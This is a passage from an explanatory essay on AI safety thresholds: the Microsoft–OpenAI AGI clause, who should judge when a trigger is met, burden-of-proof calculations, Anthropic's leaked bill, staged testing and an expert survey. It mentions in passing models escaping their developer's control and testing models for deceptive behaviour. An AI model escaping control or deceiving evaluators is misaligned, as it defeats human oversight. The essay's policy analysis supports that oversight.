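| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, including models built after AGI | To 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or to 2030 at the latest | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |

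The panel could rule only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a premature declaration but could not force an overdue one. That suited this contract, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. The same arrangement would be nearly useless for a safety threshold, where the developer usually gains by staying silent. A safety panel would need the power to open a case itself.

OpenAI's announcement did not specify who would choose the panel, how many members had to agree or how long they could take. The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition had not changed, so the panel would have had to apply the old wording. That might have worked if both companies trusted its members.

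The October terms also included a second, much clearer trigger. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, compute thresholds would limit its models. Microsoft could check a planned training run against those thresholds without needing a definition of intelligence.

#### Dates instead of a definition

Microsoft announced in April 2026 that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, although the announcement does not mention AGI. The two companies had replaced the hardest definition in their contract with calendar dates and a cap on payments. The dates make it clear exactly when each obligation ends, but they do not depend on what happens in AI.

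Five months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the "AGI era" had arrived (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft might have had to ask whether this was a formal declaration, but by September 2026 apparently none of Microsoft's rights depended on that.

OpenAI's deal with Amazon may have a similar condition. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites a report that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Anyone can verify a public listing, so if either event is enough, the companies may never have to agree on what counts as AGI.

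### Five kinds of decider

The companies had to choose between a decider that knew the technology and one they could both trust. Drafters of AI triggers have five main candidates for the decider, each with a different weakness.

| Decider | Speed | Access to evidence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Days, and it can rule before training ends | Almost complete | Least, because it bears the cost of its own finding |
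| Outside evaluator | Weeks or months | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Depends on who chooses and pays it |
| Regulator | Anywhere from hours to years | Can often demand records | Separate from the developer, but open to political pressure |
| Court | Often months or years, faster in emergencies | Mostly what the parties present | Usually high |
| Expert panel | Weeks or months once it exists | Whatever its terms provide | Depends on who appoints it |

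Most company policies let the developer judge whether it has met a trigger because it has the speed and access to do so, despite its incentive not to declare. Outside evaluators are the usual remedy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to models, training records and staff. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. For now, even competent outside evaluators must partly trust the information the company gives them.

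A developer that pays for its own evaluation and can choose among auditors will be tempted to hire the least demanding one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving to or from the industry. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. A ruling that a model is below a threshold should lapse when the facts it was based on change.

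An evaluator may also lack authority. METR disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company was to its threshold for accelerated research, but only Anthropic could declare the threshold met. Regulators have that authority and can use it quickly. In summer 2026, export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Some people in the industry worried that officials could now restrict access to a model on a whim. When regulators act quickly without published criteria, developers have little basis for planning.

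Courts are more independent of developers and ministers, but judges do not monitor models, so somebody else has to notice the danger, gather evidence and bring a case. Expert panels understand the subject better than judges, though many leading specialists have worked for AI companies or hope to.

A regime can divide the work so that the developer reports its results, an evaluator checks them, a regulator rules on them and a court hears appeals. If the regulator's ruling takes effect immediately, a slow appeal delays only the correction of a false alarm, whereas waiting for the court to finish before acting uses up the lead time.

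### The burden of proof

Every decider needs a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, which means restricting a harmless model, and M the cost of missing a dangerous one. If the chance of danger is p, restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM. Restricting it is cheaper when

p > A / (A + M).

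If M is 19 times A, the decider should act once p passes 1/20, or 5%. This agrees with the earlier example of a $50 million precaution against a $1 billion loss. A false alarm there costs $50 million. Missing the danger costs $950 million more than taking the precaution, which is 19 times the cost of a false alarm.

Ordinary legal standards imply very different ratios. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, which makes sense if both mistakes are equally bad. Criminal courts require near certainty. If that means 95%, they treat a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the reverse of the ratio above. Under the civil standard, an AI model with a 20% chance of being dangerous would go unrestricted. The expected harm would equal that of 3.8 false alarms (0.2 × 19), compared with 0.8 if the model were restricted.

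#### When the default matters more than the wording

The default matters more when more cases are unclear. Imagine that a regulator examines 100 models and finds 5 clearly dangerous, 35 clearly safe and 60 uncertain. Better wording then settles 20 of the uncertain cases, 3 as dangerous and 17 as safe. The table shows how many models the regulator would block.

| | Block only if shown to be dangerous | Block unless shown to be safe |
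|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 5 | 65 |
| Better wording | 8 | 48 |

Better wording changes 3 rulings under the first default and 17 under the second. Changing the default reverses 60 rulings under the original wording and 40 under the better wording. A legislature could therefore affect more models by setting the default, which determines who has to prove the case, than by improving the definition.

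Whether it is better to release or block uncertain models by default depends on how many of them are dangerous. If 10% of the 60 uncertain models are dangerous, releasing them all is as bad as 114 false alarms (6 × 19), while blocking them all causes 54 false alarms. If only 2% are dangerous, releasing them all is as bad as about 23 false alarms, while blocking them all causes about 59. Saturated tests make the choice harder because almost every new model is then uncertain, and blocking them all comes close to a ban.

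The default also affects how much evidence is produced. Developers hold most of the evidence, so a developer that must prove safety has a reason to run revealing tests and publish the results. If the government must prove danger, the developer may benefit from testing less thoroughly. The EU's 10²⁵ presumption puts the burden on the developer, as did the policy under which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

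#### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic has supported a much heavier burden on government. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

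In California's SB 53, the same figures help define the risks that a large developer must plan for, which is a modest duty. The leaked bill made them something the government would have to prove before it could act, which is a high barrier.

Under the draft, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to petition a federal court with a detailed case of its own, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public (A in the formula). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court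 to consider the harm of leaving the model available (M), though a judge who had just found an imminent catastrophe would presumably consider that harm anyway.

The word "imminent" is a separate problem. A model might make a biological attack likely at some point in the next two years without making one likely next month. If the safeguards take nine months to build, a government that has to wait until the danger is imminent will usually act too late.

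The bill's rules for evaluators were also weak. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examined, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, sets standards for evaluators and makes it easier to block a model. Hashim concedes that Anthropic's draft had better provisions on security and on automated AI research, but he thinks it was clearly the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government. The shutdown by telephone makes that fear understandable, and a court would have been a real protection against a repeat. But a legislature could provide that protection by allowing a quick appeal, without requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals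 would address some other complaints.

#### Amodei's outline

A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different approach in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

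Amodei wants the law to stop models that lack matching safeguards. Whether a model has them is easier to judge in time than whether a catastrophe is imminent, because an inspector can examine filters and server security before anybody attempts an attack. The waiting period requires even less proof because it applies to harmless models too. It delays some models unnecessarily, but it gives time to find real dangers.

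An outline leaves out the details that caused most of the trouble in the leaked bill. Somebody still has to decide which safeguards match which model, and a statute would have to settle whether training can go ahead when that is in doubt. If the government had to prove in court that the safeguards were inadequate, Amodei's plan could end up close to the leaked draft.

### A filter, a test and a ruling

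A single trigger has to be early, accurate and easy to run, while a staged design spreads these demands over several triggers. A filter that is easy to run picks out the models that deserve attention, a closer test examines them, and a decision-maker rules on the few that remain.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend this kind of division in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They say training compute should be the first filter, and capabilities can be the main trigger for extra safeguards. Risk estimates address the real concern most directly but are still highly unreliable, so they should mostly help people decide where to set the capability thresholds.

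The appropriate burden of proof can rise from one stage to the next. If the possible loss is $1 billion, a $1 million test is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 0.1%. The earlier precaution requires a 5% chance, and the pause requires 30%. So it is reasonable to test a model on a suspicion too weak to justify delaying it.

Testing in stages also saves money. The next table shows how 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, move through three stages. Each stage catches 90% of the dangerous models that reach it and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

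| Stage | Models examined | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter | 1,000 | 18 | 98 |
| Closer test | 116 | 16 | 10 |
| Ruling | 26 | 15 | 1 |

The regulator runs 116 tests instead of 1,000 and restricts only one harmless model. But it misses five of the 20 dangerous models, because a model cleared at any stage is left unrestricted. If the errors at each stage are independent, each stage must catch about 98.3% of dangerous models for the whole system to catch 95%. The early stages should therefore tolerate more false alarms, which only lead to another test, so that they miss fewer dangerous models.

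#### A way in for models below the line

A regime can also let a decider examine models that the filter has missed. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users.

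This power improves the Act's fit, because it could cover a small model trained on a larger one's output, or a model that became dangerous through better algorithms. But it also makes the Act harder to use beforehand. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations knows that the presumption will not apply, but cannot be sure that the Commission will not use the power on its model. The power also works only if someone notices the model. The duty to notify the Commission does not apply to developers below the threshold, so the scientists may have to rely on public benchmarks and rumours.

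### Warnings before the threshold

Some stages, such as Anthropic's sixfold buffer and its later "checkpoint" for autonomy, exist to gain time. A developer can admit to reaching a warning level more easily than the threshold itself, because the admission has smaller consequences.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests basing warnings on the smaller skills without which a dangerous action would be impossible. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, arranges these skills in zones, from basic abilities to those close to a red line. Developers would report each skill to a government AI safety institute or a similar body as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The institutes would alert one another and treat the information as more sensitive the closer the skill was to the red line. Apollo also proposes using these skills as more precise tripwires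 in companies' safety policies.

Testing for a necessary skill can rule out the full ability if the model lacks that skill, but a model that has it may still be far from the full ability. Testing several such skills gives a better idea of the distance, provided that they are all necessary. That is hard to know beforehand, because a model may take a route that nobody considered, just as a person with a calculator can do accounts without learning long division.

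The warning must also come early enough to act on, and faster progress shortens the time between the skill that triggers it and the full ability. As progress accelerated, drafters would have to tie the warning to earlier skills, which would flag more models that are harmless.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. This would link each increase in ability to a response, as an if-then commitment does. The companies would still need a shared way to tell when a model had moved up a step.

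### Thresholds stated as levels of risk

Other industries often define their triggers as levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

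A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance of a certain harm. Its main attraction is that people must state how much danger they will accept, instead of leaving that judgement implicit in a phrase such as "significantly help". It could also make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing its own results. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, because the choice means weighing harms against benefits for society as a whole.

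Evaluators can then work backwards to a capability threshold. Say a government accepts a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of a successful biological attack, and expects 50 attempts a year by people using the model. Each attempt's chance of success can then rise by at most 0.002 percentage points. If one in 1,000 attackers who complete the laboratory work goes on to succeed, the model can increase the share of attackers who complete that work by up to 2 percentage points. This 2-point increase is the capability threshold, which a laboratory trial could in principle test.

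But the result depends heavily on guesses. If one in 100 of those attackers would succeed, the limit falls to 0.2 points. The 2025 laboratory trial was too small to reliably detect an increase of either size. Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from parts they have tested many times, but nobody has comparable records of attacks planned with AI. A company that wants to release its model can also choose the more optimistic guess at every step.

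Koessler and colleagues advise against basing a strict decision rule on a risk threshold alone. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions, both directly and by helping to set capability thresholds, and to carry more weight if risk estimates become more reliable.

### What experts wanted from thresholds

The fullest evidence on what specialists think of these designs comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD. In September and October 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts: 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers outside it. In all, 166 took part, though not everyone answered every question. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

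| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| State actors should verify it | 0.89 |
| AI companies should verify it | 0.79 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
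| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts cared a good deal about the qualifications of whoever decides. Their support for outside auditors fell from 1.28 to 0.46 when the statement allowed unaccredited ones. Allowing unaccredited auditors is also one of the complaints about Anthropic's leaked bill.

Their answers also broadly support staging. They agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes (1.13), that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and that capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards (1.21). They agreed less strongly with using compute to select models for closer scrutiny (0.68). Respondents from private companies leaned against this (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Companies would bear the burden of the scrutiny,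 but they may also know more about how loosely compute corresponds to ability.

The experts gave more weight to whether a trigger can be settled afterwards than to whether it can be used beforehand. They strongly favoured checking systems against thresholds before release (1.46) but were nearly neutral about checking before training (0.46). Some may have doubted that anyone could learn much about a model that did not yet exist. But a check before release is too late for any safeguard that must be in place during training, such as protection against theft.

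Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive and warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey predates most of the evidence on reasoning models and saturated tests. Its average scores measure opinion, so they cannot show that a design works, but they are more useful for showing where experts disagree. On average, the experts agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and were exactly neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release. A compute filter and a good test can reduce 1,000 models to 26, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for those 26 and whether the safeguards are adequate.
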